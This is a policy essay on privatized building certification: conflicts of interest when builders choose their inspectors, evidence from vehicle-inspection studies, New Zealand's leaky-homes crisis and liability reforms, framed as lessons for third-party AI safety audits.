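# Lessons from privatized building inspection for third-party AI safety certification

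## What does a building certifier do, and why were builders allowed to hire one?

Building control is the checking of construction work against a legal code of minimum standards for things such as structure, fire safety and drainage. For most of the twentieth century, public inspectors employed by a council or state did this work. From the 1980s, several governments let the builder, meaning whoever commissions or carries out the work, hire a private certifier instead. The certifier (called, for example, an approved inspector in England, a building surveyor in Victoria and a private provider in Florida) checks the work against the code and signs it off. A rule that lets the inspected party choose its own inspector is known as client choice. Laws of 2026 in Illinois, California and Connecticut are creating a similar market for safety audits of artificial intelligence, and the building trade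 has forty years' experience with such a market.

### From plans to occupation

In Florida, for example, the statute *Alternative plans review and inspection* (2026) covers every step a certifier takes on a new house. The first step is plan approval, in which the certifier checks the drawings against the state building code and swears an affidavit that they comply. The owner files the affidavit with the permit application. The local building official, who runs code enforcement for the area, may check that the forms are complete and look at matters outside the code, such as floodplain rules, but generally may not repeat the certifier's review of the plans. If the official reports no deficiency within ten business days, the permit counts as approved.

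The certifier then inspects the site in stages, each before the next trade covers the last one's work. On an ordinary house, the inspector checks the foundation trenches and their steel before the crew pours concrete, then the frame and its fixings, then the pipes and wiring while the walls are still open. The inspector also checks fire protection, such as the fire-resisting board between house and garage and the seals where pipes pass through it. A Florida certifier must carry out every inspection the code requires, in person or by video. When something fails, the certifier posts a notice and has to inspect the repair before anyone covers it. The certifier sends the record of each inspection to the local official within four business days.

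After the last visit, the certifier's firm signs a certificate of compliance that lists the inspections. In it, the firm swears that "to the best of my knowledge and belief" the work matches the approved plans and the code. The official then issues the certificate of occupancy, which allows people to move in. For a one- or two-family house, the official has two business days to object to the paperwork, which again counts as approved if the official doesn't respond.

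### What an inspector can and cannot see

A completion certificate is a statement that the inspector took reasonable steps to be satisfied that the work complies, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), a review that the British government appointed after the Grenfell Tower fire. Many buyers think it guarantees more. The panel says that building control does not guarantee quality or find every defect, and that an inspector does not replace a clerk of works, whom a client employs to watch a site from day to day. The client, the designers and the contractors remain legally responsible for meeting the code.

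The limits on inspection are partly physical. An inspector makes a handful of visits over several months, and work continues between them. The inspector can count the steel bars in a trench but cannot tell by eye how strong the concrete will be, or what lies behind a wall that a crew closed the day before. Some faults take years to show. The economist Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, describes the Mediterranean-style houses that became popular in New Zealand in the 1990s. They had no eaves and a smooth plaster-like cladding, often fixed to the timber frame without a drainage gap. Wind drove rain in through small cracks, the water could not get out, and the frame rotted behind a wall that looked sound.

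Inspectors still catch many defects. Monty Kapavik, who runs code enforcement in the small Tennessee town of Nolensville, said in WKMS's *New law allows Tennessee developers to hire their own building safety inspectors* (2024) that about a third of his staff's inspections end in a failure. Kapavik was arguing against private inspection, and his figure covers only one town, but it gives some idea of how much faulty work would otherwise end up behind plaster.

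A home buyer is much less able than the inspector to judge how a house was built. Once the house is finished, checking the frame or the wiring would mean cutting the walls open, and most buyers would not know what to look for. Buyers, tenants and later owners all rely on a certificate from someone they did not choose or pay and will probably never meet.

### Why governments opened the job to private firms

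In England, the pressure for private certification came from the building industry. Councils had made and enforced their own building byelaws since 1858, and builders had complained about the system for nearly as long. National regulations replaced the byelaws in the 1960s and 1970s, but Ley, a surveyor who was himself an approved inspector, finds in his history *Building Control UK* that the 1974 legislation added bureaucracy and often got in the industry's way. In December 1979 the environment secretary told the National House Building Council (NHBC), a house-builders' body, that a reformed system had to be simple, be funded entirely by fees, and allow as much self-regulation and as little government interference as possible. Ley names the NHBC as the original instigator of the change. Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament, shows that by July 1982 ministers were presenting private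 certification as an optional alternative to the council that would give owners flexibility and choice.

In the Commons debate of December 1983 (Hansard, 1983), the Labour member John Fraser said that the council system drew no serious complaints and that almost nobody outside the NHBC wanted it changed. The Conservative Teddy Taylor called the bill "splendid" but asked whether a "cosy relationship" might develop between builders and the people approving their work. The minister, Ian Gow, accepted that inspectors should generally have no interest in the work they supervised, but he wanted an exception for minor works. He also wanted the details in regulations, which the government could tighten later if they proved too loose.

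The Building Act followed in 1984. *The Building Act 1984 (Commencement No. 1) Order 1985* (UK Government, 1985) gives the option of using a private certifier to "the person intending to carry out the work", so from the start the party under inspection could choose its inspector. The first certifier, a subsidiary of the NHBC, had no private rival until 1997. According to Hansard's *building control* entry on its approval, it could supervise dwellings of up to four storeys.

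New Zealand's Building Act 1991 also aimed to end a council monopoly, in the hope that competition would improve the service. It came with a performance-based code, which changed the inspector's work more deeply. Such a code states the required result and leaves the method open. An older, prescriptive code might fix the size and spacing of the timbers in a wall, while a performance-based code requires the wall to carry its load and keep the weather out. Layton explains that builders could follow officially approved documents or propose an "alternative solution", which the checker judged by comparing it with those documents, by tests and by expert advice. The aim was to let builders innovate and so raise productivity. Britain, Japan and Australia made similar changes around the same time.

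Judging an unfamiliar design takes more expertise than checking it against a table of dimensions, and small public offices struggle to keep experts on staff. By Layton's figures, the average New Zealand council handled roughly 1,000 building consents a year around 2011, and councils outside the big cities handled far fewer. Joe Belcher, a Florida consultant, told Construction Dive around 2016 that he reviewed high-rise plans for small jurisdictions that had no one on staff who could. A private firm can use one fire engineer to serve dozens of towns. Neighbouring councils could also share one, so the shortage of expertise supports pooling specialists and only indirectly supports letting the builder choose among them.

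| Place | Law | Who could hire the certifier |
|---|---|---|
| England (with Wales) | Building Act 1984, in operation from November 1985 | The person intending to carry out the work |
| New Zealand | Building Act 1991 | The owner |
| Victoria | Building Act 1993 | The owner, or a builder acting for the owner |
| New South Wales | Planning law amendments, in force from 1998 | The person with the benefit of the development consent |
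| Japan | 1998 amendment of the Building Standards Act | The party commissioning the building |
| Turkey | Building Inspection Law of 2001 | The owner |

Several of these governments later narrowed the choice or took it away.

### New laws in the United States

American states have been moving towards private inspection. Florida has allowed it since 2002 and widened it again in 2026. The latest bill passed by votes of 37 to 0 and 109 to 0, according to the Florida Senate's summary *Building Permits and Inspections*, and the governor approved it on 6 May. If the builder on a commercial project uses a certifier for everything, the local authority must now cut its permit fee by at least half or lose the right to charge any fee. A local official may inspect work that a certifier has passed only if the official knows that the certifier skipped a required inspection. This all but rules out back-checks,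 in which officials reinspect a sample of passed work to test the certifier. Local authorities may still audit each firm up to four times a year, with five business days' notice, to check that its certifiers did and recorded their inspections. They can also still stop work that poses an immediate danger.

Tennessee's act took effect on 1 October 2024. Governor Bill Lee, who came to politics from the construction industry, had made it a priority. According to the Tennessee State Fire Marshal's Office's *Third-Party Plans Examination and Inspection FAQ*, a builder may use a private inspector from the first day of a project. The inspector submits a sworn report, and the local authority has ten business days to approve it, reject it or ask for more information. If the authority does not respond, the report goes to the Fire Marshal's Office, which has another ten business days. Public officials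 therefore still make the final decision, but they do so by reviewing reports.

Other states treat the private inspector as a remedy for delay. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Construction Inspection Efficiency Act* (2026) would let a builder hire a private inspector only if the public one fails to come within ten business days or by another agreed date. Two senators introduced the bill in May 2026. The builder could use the private inspector for the late inspection and those directly tied to it, and the public department would keep the rest of the project. The bill would bar inspectors from projects in which they, their firm or close associates have a financial stake, but the inspection fee alone would not count as one. In October 2025, California enacted a law for small residential buildings that covers plan checks but not site inspections. As introduced, it applied where the city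 took, or expected to take, more than 30 days. Texas passed a law in 2023 that also made the private option depend on a missed deadline, as Glock (2024) notes in a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank.

### The case for private inspection

Supporters argue first that waiting costs builders money. A builder who has bought land and drawn down a loan pays interest until there is something to sell, and buyers bear part of that cost. Rachel Blackhurst, who speaks for commercial property firms in Tennessee, told the Tennessee Lookout, in a report that WKMS republished, that her members wanted predictability as well as speed.

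Public departments struggle to supply either, because construction booms and slumps while their staffing changes slowly. Belcher recalled that Florida's departments laid people off in the recession and that many never came back, some having found better pay with private inspection firms. A 2025 analysis by the Texas Legislature describes cities that cannot hire fast enough and builders left idle. Private firms can handle the extra work during booms. An official in Charleston, South Carolina, told Construction Dive that the city used them to avoid hiring in good years and firing in bad ones, though it kept foundation inspections for its own staff.

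Supporters also say the public gives up no protection. They argue that the certifier applies the same code as the public inspector, in many places holds the same licence, and has more to lose. Glock points out that governments often grant themselves immunity for their inspectors' mistakes, while private firms must answer for theirs. *California Residential Private Permitting Review Act* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Housing and Community Development's staff analysis of the state's bill, makes the same point. It adds that California already set deadlines for permits, but a builder whose city missed one had to complain to a state agency and wait, whereas a builder with the right to go elsewhere could do so at once.

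Public inspection also has conflicts of interest. England's panel, which wants to end the practice of letting clients choose their inspector, found that councils inspect their own building projects and that some have pushed their inspectors to compete for fees. Many towns do not have a neutral, well-staffed public inspector as an alternative to a private certifier.

The evidence of delay is much stronger for plan review than for routine site inspection. When the Tennessee Lookout asked public departments across the state, they reported average waits for an inspection ranging from the same day to six days. Nashville, with about 145,000 inspections a year, reported a day and a half. These figures suggest there was little delay to fix in routine inspection. Blackhurst spoke of three to eighteen months on some projects but declined to say where. Permits take much longer than site inspections.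 In California in 2023, approved housing projects waited an average of 151 days for a building permit if they were detached houses and 377 days if they had five or more units, although those figures include time that applicants spent on their own corrections. Sudden surges in demand can also cause long waits for inspections. After severe hailstorms, Denver's backlog of roof inspections grew to more than three months.

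### The same terms in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, a general-purpose system that only a few companies have the money and computing power to train. An evaluation is a test of such a model. For example, testers might set it a series of hacking tasks and record how many it completes. In an audit, an outside body examines the model or the company behind it against stated criteria. The auditors may rerun evaluations, read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company kept to its safety framework, its published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. A certificate is a signed statement, which may follow the audit, that the model or the company met a given standard on a given date. In the Florida house, the evaluation would be a pressure test on the pipes, the audit would be the certifier's plan review and site visits together, and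 the certificate would be the sworn page at the end. Even an accurate test score may not show whether a model is safe to release, because someone first has to decide what score is good enough.

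## Why might a certifier chosen by the builder go easy?

A private certifier owes a legal duty to the public and has a contract with a client. The two conflict whenever work fails an inspection, because fixing the fault costs the builder money and causes delays, and the builder often decides which certifier gets the next job. Even without a bribe, this conflict can lead a certifier to accept a doubtful reading of the code or spend less time on site, while still feeling honest.

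### Four kinds of pressure

The pressure to go easy starts with the need to be chosen. Certifiers depend on repeat business, according to *Integrity of private building surveyors and their role in enforcement* (2021), a discussion paper from the Australian Building Codes Board, which writes the country's building code. Repeat business comes from builders and designers with many projects, and seldom from a family that builds one house. Brad Kane, a Canberra accountant, told the ACT Legislative Assembly's *Inquiry into building quality in the ACT* (2019) that his builder had mentioned a certifier who was "very easy" and "got heaps of work". As the owner, Kane could have picked someone else, but he had not thought of it, and said he would not have known how to tell one certifier from another.

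Certifiers also face pressure after they are hired, because the client can withhold the fee. Some Australian states had partly addressed this by 2021. Certifiers in Victoria and New South Wales could ask for payment in advance, and Queensland's law entitled them to the agreed fee even if they refused the application. However, a certifier paid in advance could go bankrupt before doing the inspections. On larger projects, the owner may also transfer the certifier's contract to the builder, who then tends to treat the certifier as part of the design team.

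A client can also dismiss a certifier halfway through a project and look for one who will agree. In 2021, Queensland and Western Australia had no law preventing this. In Victoria, New South Wales and Tasmania, a new certifier could take over only if the owner and both certifiers agreed, or if the government consented. The Australian Building Codes Board wanted to require government consent every time, because a certifier on bad terms with a client might give in and leave. It also recorded the main objection to such rules, which is that they tie the builder to a strict certifier for only one project, after which the builder can hire somebody else and tell others to do the same.

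Finally, many certifiers sell advice on how to meet the code. A firm that advises a builder on one project and certifies another could lose both sources of income each time it refuses a certificate. If it advises and certifies on the same project, it also judges its own advice. Victoria and Tasmania barred certifiers from a job if its designer had employed or engaged them in the previous 12 months. The board proposed a similar bar for certifiers who had recently advised the owner or the builder, though it asked whether rural areas would have enough certifiers left.

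### How lower fees become shorter inspections

In most trades, customers eventually complain when a firm lowers its price by doing worse work. But a builder who wants a quick approval has no reason to complain about a rushed inspection, so certifiers compete mainly on price, speed and how little trouble they cause.

Suppose a certifier charges $2,000 for a house, which pays for 20 hours at $100 an hour. Travel, forms and record-keeping take eight hours, leaving 12 for reading the plans and inspecting the work. If a rival offers to do the job for $1,500 and the certifier matches that price, those tasks still take eight hours and only seven are left for checking. A 25% cut in the fee has reduced checking time by more than 40%. The certificate looks the same as before, and another rival can then undercut the $1,500 price.

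These figures are invented, but certifiers describe the same process. In *Constructing Building Integrity*, a fact sheet from a Griffith University research project, Bazen (2024) reports that the Australian certifiers interviewed felt commercial pressure to do and charge as little as possible. They said that most certifiers wanted to do the right thing, but that weak oversight made ethical behaviour unprofitable. The fact sheet gives no data on fees or hours, so it doesn't show how much checking has declined. The Building Control Independent Panel found that English council inspectors have to compete for fees, so they face the same pressure.

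### A simple model

Now take a certifier who has found a defect and cares only about money. Reporting it pays if

**p × L > q × V**

where

- p is the chance that someone later catches the certifier for passing the defect;
- L is what the certifier then loses, in damages, fines or a suspended licence;
- q is the chance that reporting the defect drives the client away;
- V is what the client is worth to the certifier, including future jobs and any other services.

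Suppose the client is worth $20,000 and the chance of losing it, q, is 0.5. The chance of being caught is 2%, and the loss would be $200,000. The expected loss from passing the defect (the left side) is 0.02 × 200,000 = $4,000, and the expected loss from reporting it (the right side) is 0.5 × 20,000 = $10,000. The certifier therefore passes the defect, even though the possible loss from being caught is ten times what the client is worth.

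Each of the usual reforms changes one of the four terms. The table gives the value of each term at which this certifier would start to report the defect, if the other three stayed the same.

| Reform | Effect | Certifier reports the defect if |
|---|---|---|
| Independent allocation, in which someone other than the client assigns the certifier | Lowers q | q is below 0.2 |
| Back-checks on a sample of passed work | Raises p | p is above 0.05 |
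| Heavier liability or penalties | Raises L | L is above $500,000 |
| A ban on selling other services to the same client | Lowers V | V is below $8,000 |

Reforms that would each fail alone can also work together. Doubling p to 0.04 raises the left side to $8,000, which is still less than the right side. Cutting q to 0.3 instead lowers the right side to $6,000, which is still more than the left side. With both changes, the left side is larger, so the certifier reports the defect. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat combined reforms in this way.

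The inequality has no term for harm to the people who will live in the building. A missing fire barrier could kill a family, but that risk affects this certifier's decision only through L, and only if a court or regulator makes the certifier pay.

The model also assumes that the certifier has already found the defect. A certifier that stands to lose by reporting defects has little reason to look hard for them, and missing a defect is easier to excuse than hiding one. Lenient certifiers may therefore cut visits short more often than they make false statements, which would make their leniency harder to prove.

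Many certifiers would report a defect out of conscience, even if it lost them money. But when builders choose their certifiers, anyone who reports a defect risks losing the client to a more lenient certifier. Work can therefore shift to lenient certifiers even if no certifier becomes less strict.

### Evidence from car inspections

The best evidence on whether competition for clients makes inspectors lenient comes from vehicle emissions testing. New York State licenses private garages to test emissions and lets each driver choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million of these tests, carried out by 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage could not attract drivers by charging less, but it could attract them by passing their cars.

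Most stations also repaired cars, and the repairs were worth far more than the test. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost about $2,200 a year, and a garage typically kept half of that as gross margin. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

Bennett and colleagues compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They adjusted for a car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and the neighbourhood. Each extra competitor raised the chance of a pass by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each competitor turned slightly more than one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect. They estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests, equal to about 2% of all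 recorded failures, if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles.

Areas with many stations might have higher pass rates for some innocent reason, or because mechanics there learn tricks from their neighbours. To test these explanations, the researchers looked at 442 stations that served only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These stations had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also had no measurable effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to shop around.

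A change in the testing rules provided further evidence of cheating. The test reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes just beforehand, but this leaves some of the computer's self-checks unfinished until the car has been driven for a while. New York accepted two unfinished checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a pattern that is hard to explain without cheating.

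New stations reacted to competition more strongly than established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. If certifiers behave the same way, opening the market to new firms could make inspection more lenient at first, even if the surviving firms become more careful later.

All this happened while the state was actively supervising the stations. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits. Those audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. A station that cheated many times a year still had little chance of losing its licence over any one car.

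Bennett and colleagues caution that their results do not definitively prove causation, because garages choose where to open. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, addressed this problem in a study of 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015. They used instrumental variables, a statistical method that here relies on changes in competition unrelated to how strict the stations are. They found that competition made inspectors more lenient, even though Sweden regulates its inspection market heavily and designed it to discourage rule-breaking.

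Both studies concern cars, and the New York study cannot show what happens when inspectors also compete on price. This section's evidence of leniency in building certification, which comes from testimony and interviews, is weaker. But there is reason to expect a larger effect in building, because certifiers, especially under a performance-based code, exercise more judgement than a mechanic who tests a car through its computer. Where American and Mexican inspectors relied on an older exhaust-pipe test that was easier to manipulate, researchers have estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed passed by fraud.

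### Can reputation keep certifiers strict?

Defenders of private certification reply that a certifier has a reputation to protect. A firm that approves dangerous buildings should lose the trust of buyers, lenders and insurers, and face lawsuits. Competition might even help. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes research in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates, and misconduct damaged a company's later performance only if it had strong competitors. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that even a market of many small firms can avoid misconduct, for example if firms respond to new competitors by specialising or if the wrongful act provokes an emotional response. Such a response may well make a blocked fire escape harder for a certifier to ignore than a missing form.

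Competition can punish misconduct that customers dislike, but drivers in New York wanted their cars to pass, so competition rewarded lenient garages. Supporting the reply therefore requires cases in which the inspected party pays the inspector and the inspector is still strict. Lytton (2014) offers two such cases in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods and building materials for fire safety since the 1890s. Fire insurers funded it at first, but from 1916 its funding came from fees charged to the manufacturers whose products it tested. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, banned gifts, and rotated its inspectors in larger regions. Outside experts with no commercial interest in the products had to approve its results.

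The other is kosher food. In 1925 a New York City department estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Private agencies, led by the Orthodox Union, later took over most certification. The Union put its inspectors on fixed salaries and had food companies pay its central office, so that no inspector depended directly on the company he inspected. Between 2005 and 2010, state officials made more than 3,700 inspections of nearly 900 kosher food plants in New York and found four violations.

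Lytton admits that this evidence is not conclusive. Nobody has an objective measure of how strict UL's standards ought to be, and the agencies themselves supply much of the data on kosher errors. He also notes that a private auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. He argues that private certification can be reliable under certain market conditions, backed by a sense of mission and close professional ties. House building lacks most of these conditions.

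Manufacturers wanted the UL mark because insurers, city governments and shoppers asked for it, and a mark that nobody trusted would have been worth little. UL and the Orthodox Union therefore had to compete on reliability. A builder, by contrast, needs a certificate because the law requires one, and can get it from any licensed certifier. Few buyers know who signed it, so hiring a strict certifier cannot help the builder sell the house for more.

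Both systems also had people outside the certifier who watched for its mistakes. About 8% of kosher consumers are religiously observant, and they study labels, ring the agencies' hotlines and warn each other about errors. Fire insurers investigated fires for signs that UL had approved a faulty product. Home buyers can't easily do the same. David McKay told the ACT Legislative Assembly inquiry about a house he bought in Canberra, whose drains lay two metres underground. He had doubts before he bought it, but no other certifier would check the first one's work. The drains failed in heavy rain five years later, and he spent about $10,000 on plumbing that neither the warranty nor his insurance covered.

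Owners who do discover defects often keep quiet, so the certifier's reputation is unlikely to suffer. Gary Petherbridge, who led a network of apartment owners, told the inquiry that owners feared for the value of their homes. He also said that some builders knew they would be gone within two years, before the problems appeared.

Kosher agencies also check one another. The agency that certifies an ice cream depends on whoever certified the vanilla, because one non-kosher ingredient makes the whole product non-kosher. Five agencies control more than 80% of the American market, which makes it easier for them to agree on standards and pressure any agency that falls short. Building certifiers rely on certificates from engineers and other specialists, but they rarely have to risk their reputation on another certifier's work. A few large firms could dominate building certification too, but size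 would not make them strict if their customers were builders who prefer leniency.

Building certification most resembles Lytton's cases in its professional ethic. UL's engineers accepted lower pay than they could have earned elsewhere, and kosher inspectors see their work as a religious duty. The building certifiers in Bazen's project also stressed public safety, and in 2021 their professional institute adopted a scheme to monitor and enforce its members' standards. But commercial pressure can change even a body with a strong sense of mission. As rivals took some of its market, UL moved its testing and certification into for-profit units in 2012 to compete.

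Some builders want a strict certifier, especially those who will own the building for decades and pay for its repairs. Petherbridge gave the example of Canberra's airport, where the company that put up the buildings still owned them and had built them to need little maintenance. An owner like that has no reason to change certifiers over a reported defect, because the report saves it a future bill. In the model, q is then close to zero, and letting the client choose the certifier does little harm.

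## Can liability and insurance keep certifiers careful?

A certifier who passes bad work may have to pay for the repairs, and that risk could make certifiers strict even when their clients prefer leniency. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers a professional's liability for negligent work, should strengthen the effect because it gives home owners someone to collect from and gives insurers a reason to avoid careless certifiers. New Zealand relied on this arrangement in the 1990s, but by 2003 many of the new houses were rotting and most insurers were refusing to cover certifiers for leaks.

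### New Zealand's leaky homes

The Building Act 1991 ended the councils' monopoly on inspection. A new regulator, the Building Industry Authority, approved private certifiers and required them to hold insurance that met its standards, according to Scoop's *Make Or Break Decision Expected From BIA*. The adjudicator in a later leaky-home dispute, the Ministry of Justice's *Godinich v Guan Thye Heng Co Ltd*, said private certifiers did much of the work that only councils had done before.

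The commission that designed the new system had also wanted a compulsory guarantee on houses, but the legislation left it out. Laxon, a New Zealand Herald journalist, quotes the later official inquiry's view that the guarantee would have gone "a long way" towards making somebody accountable.

By the end of the decade, many of the fashionable Mediterranean-style houses were leaking. In February 2002 the authority asked a group led by Don Hunn, a former State Services Commissioner, to find out why. In *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002) described timber frames that had substantially rotted within two years of construction and warned that balconies could collapse. Their best data came from a company that had inspected 287 houses for prospective buyers. About 60% let in unacceptable amounts of water, although critics said the sample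 was unrepresentative.

Layton reports the most thorough estimate of the damage, which the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers produced in 2009. Their central estimate was 42,000 failed homes, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and NZ$11.3 billion in repairs and related costs in 2008 dollars, or about NZ$270,000 a home. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, cites other experts who put the cost at NZ$23 billion for 89,000 buildings. Both figures include some houses that would have leaked under the old rules too, so neither measures the harm done by the 1991 act. Layton thinks it just conceivable that the act's benefits outweighed its costs.

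Insurers noticed the problem late. In August 2002 Hunn and colleagues found that neither banks nor insurers saw a need to change their business policies. Six months later most insurers were cancelling certifiers' cover for leaks, rot and mould, according to Good Returns' *Government fund may replace leaky building insurance* (2003). Laxon describes a certifier, McLaughlan, who had no relevant claims against her. Every insurer she tried, in New Zealand and abroad, turned her down because she had inspected many leak-prone buildings. "We want nothing to do with this account any more," Allianz wrote. Lumley General reasoned that builders had not changed their methods and so were probably still putting up leaky buildings.

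The insurance requirement then closed the market. The policies still available excluded leaks, so the authority would not renew certifiers' licences as they expired. A1 Certifiers was the first firm to shut. The authority also restricted Approved Building Certifiers in December 2002, according to Building Today's *Independent building certifiers*. The government considered setting up its own insurance fund. By April 2004, an owner who proved that an inspector was liable for a leaky home had little chance of compensation, according to Landlords.co.nz's *Leaky Home Insurance Scare* (2004).

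The Building Act 2004 gave the work to building consent authorities, which must pass an outside assessment of their skills, resources and procedures and then register with the government. Private firms could still apply if they had arrangements to protect consumers. Around 2011, Layton counted 69 registered councils and no private firms.

Insurance can make certifiers careful if careful certifiers pay less for it or can get it more easily. McLaughlan's insurers judged her by the type of building she had inspected, and by then it was too late for her to inspect those buildings differently.

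### How much was due to private certification?

Many of the causes were unrelated to who employed the inspector. A 1995 change to the timber standard let builders use untreated pine, which rots quickly once wet. The new claddings relied on sealed joints, which could fail quickly. Builders left out flashings, the strips that lead water away from joints and windows, and some did not understand their purpose. Trade training had weakened. A large site could have more than 50 subcontractors, and Hunn and colleagues heard that nobody took overall responsibility any more.

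The code's official method for checking whether a house's windows, doors and cladding kept out water was only nine lines long. The rules on structural strength were far more detailed, so inspectors focused on those. For new claddings they relied on product appraisals, mostly from BRANZ, the industry's research association. BRANZ had appraised about 26 cladding systems, but Hunn and colleagues knew of no specific test of whether rain got through them.

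Similar leaks had already appeared in Vancouver and North Carolina, which had different building laws. In New Zealand, large housing companies using familiar, standard designs generally avoided the problem, although they built under the same act. Both facts suggest that the design and construction of a house mattered more than the type of inspector.

Council inspectors also passed leaky homes. The people Hunn and colleagues interviewed saw "little distinction" between the performance of councils and certifiers, and thought it good to have a choice. Councils had their own pressures, since some judged staff by how many consents they issued and how quickly they inspected, and some local politicians wanted to attract developers. The report concluded that neither the councils' failings nor the certifiers' were a fundamental cause of the leaks.

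That conclusion rests on confidential interviews, and the report does not compare leak rates between houses passed by councils and houses passed by certifiers. Even if the two performed equally, private certification could still be partly to blame, because competing for the same work may have led both to inspect less. The law did not require any inspections, only that the checker be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that the building met the code. There was little sign that anyone inspected the flashings before the cladding covered them, and several people gave the same explanation: "the market level of inspection fees will not allow it". Government pressure to keep compliance costs down could also have reduced inspections, even without any private firms.

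Private certification also made it unclear who could approve what. A certifier could approve only the types of work its licence covered and passed the rest to the council. Hunn and colleagues found widespread confusion about whether some certifiers could approve unusual cladding.

Private certification probably made the crisis worse, but it was not the main cause. With the same timber, cladding and code, public inspectors alone would still have passed many leaky homes. The evidence does not support putting a percentage on private certification's share of the crisis.

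### Who pays when the builder has gone

New Zealand's courts apply joint and several liability, which lets an owner recover the whole loss from any party that negligently contributed to it. That party can then claim shares from the other responsible parties, if they still exist and have money. Under proportionate liability, the main alternative, each party pays only its own share, and the owner bears the share of anyone who cannot pay.

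Suppose a leaking house needs NZ$400,000 of repairs. The council approved drawings that showed no flashings, the builder installed none, and the certifier did not notice. A court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the builder, 20% to the certifier and 20% to the council.

| Who can still pay | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Builder $240,000, certifier $80,000, council $80,000 | The same |
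| Certifier and council | Certifier $200,000, council $200,000 | Certifier $80,000, council $80,000, owner $240,000 |
| Council only | Council $400,000 | Council $80,000, owner $320,000 |

In the last row, the council pays five times its share under joint and several liability. It is entitled to recover $320,000 from the builder and the certifier, but cannot because both are insolvent. Under proportionate liability, the owner bears that $320,000 loss instead.

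Cases like the one in the last row were common. According to the inquiry extracts that Laxon published, some developers wound up their companies as soon as a project was finished so that buyers could not sue them. Building Today describes a leaking complex of 60 homes in Auckland where two insurers were the only defendants left with money. The insurers argued that an exclusion clause in the policy released them, which would have left the owners with nothing. Councils can raise local taxes and cannot disappear, so they were often the "last person standing", as Layton puts it. After the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2010 that councils owed owners a duty of care, the government offered a settlement in which it and the council would each pay a quarter of the approved repair costs if the owner agreed not to sue either of them.

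Owners can also run out of time, because the law bars claims brought ten years or more after the faulty work or inspection. Mosley describes 61 townhouses in Mount Albert, Auckland, built around 2000, where private inspectors acting for the council missed badly installed flashings. The full extent of the defects emerged only in 2024, when it was too late to sue the inspectors. One unit had sold for $850,000, and the next sale was for about $420,000.

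Neither liability rule puts much pressure on a certifier with few assets. A company that owns $50,000 and has no insurance can lose only $50,000, however large the court's award, so heavier liability barely changes its incentives. Joint and several liability puts the pressure on the council instead, and the council may respond by relying on documents to protect itself. Hunn and colleagues found that councils increasingly asked for producer statements, in which a designer or contractor vouches for the work, to limit their liability. Lawyers had also advised councils and certifiers that a product appraisal should be reason enough to approve a cladding.

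New Zealand's Law Commission reviewed joint and several liability in 1998 and 2014 and both times recommended keeping it. *Risk, liability and insurance in the building sector*, a policy statement by the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, sets out the reasoning. If one wrongdoer cannot pay, another should bear the loss before a blameless owner does. The commission found no sound evidence that proportionate liability leads to more efficient behaviour. Experience in Australia suggested that it could make cases longer and more expensive, because a court has to assess everyone's share. The commission did recommend capping councils' liability.

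### New Zealand's 2026 reforms

The government now wants to adopt proportionate liability, the rule that the commission rejected. New Zealand Parliament's *Building Amendment Bill* would apply it to building work that receives consent a year or more after the bill becomes law. To protect owners, the bill would require a warranty on new houses, small and medium-sized apartment buildings, and major renovations worth $100,000 or more. The warranty would cover all defective work for at least one year and structural defects for ten, and would pass to later owners. Architects, engineers and other design professionals would need professional indemnity insurance, but people who inspect work or issue consents for a council or other consent authority would not.

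In the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026), the minister, Chris Penk, said that councils had been paying for defects they did not cause. That overstates the problem, since a council pays only if a court finds that it contributed to the loss. The government's stronger argument is that a council that may have to pay for the whole loss becomes too cautious, which slows building, while the other parties feel less responsible. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that councils, unlike private firms, cannot choose whether to take part in construction. But it adds that the government has not explained what has changed since it rejected broad proportionate liability in 2014.

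Much of the industry's support for proportionate liability depended on protections for owners. The Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Shift to Proportionate Liability for Building and Construction* reports that the people consulted wanted it introduced alongside measures such as warranties, and that officials had no monetary estimate of its costs. Yet the bill would let the government suspend the warranty and insurance requirements for up to two years at a time if cover became scarce or expensive. The bill's explanatory note does not describe any power to suspend proportionate liability as well. If insurers withdrew as they did in 2002 and 2003, owners could lose the warranty and still have no right to recover an insolvent builder's share from the council.

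Gould points out in *Proportionate liability a paradigm shift in accountability for defective building work* that large apartment complexes would have no mandatory warranty. That is a serious gap, because the inquiry found that the leaks were most prevalent in developers' projects, particularly those with many units.

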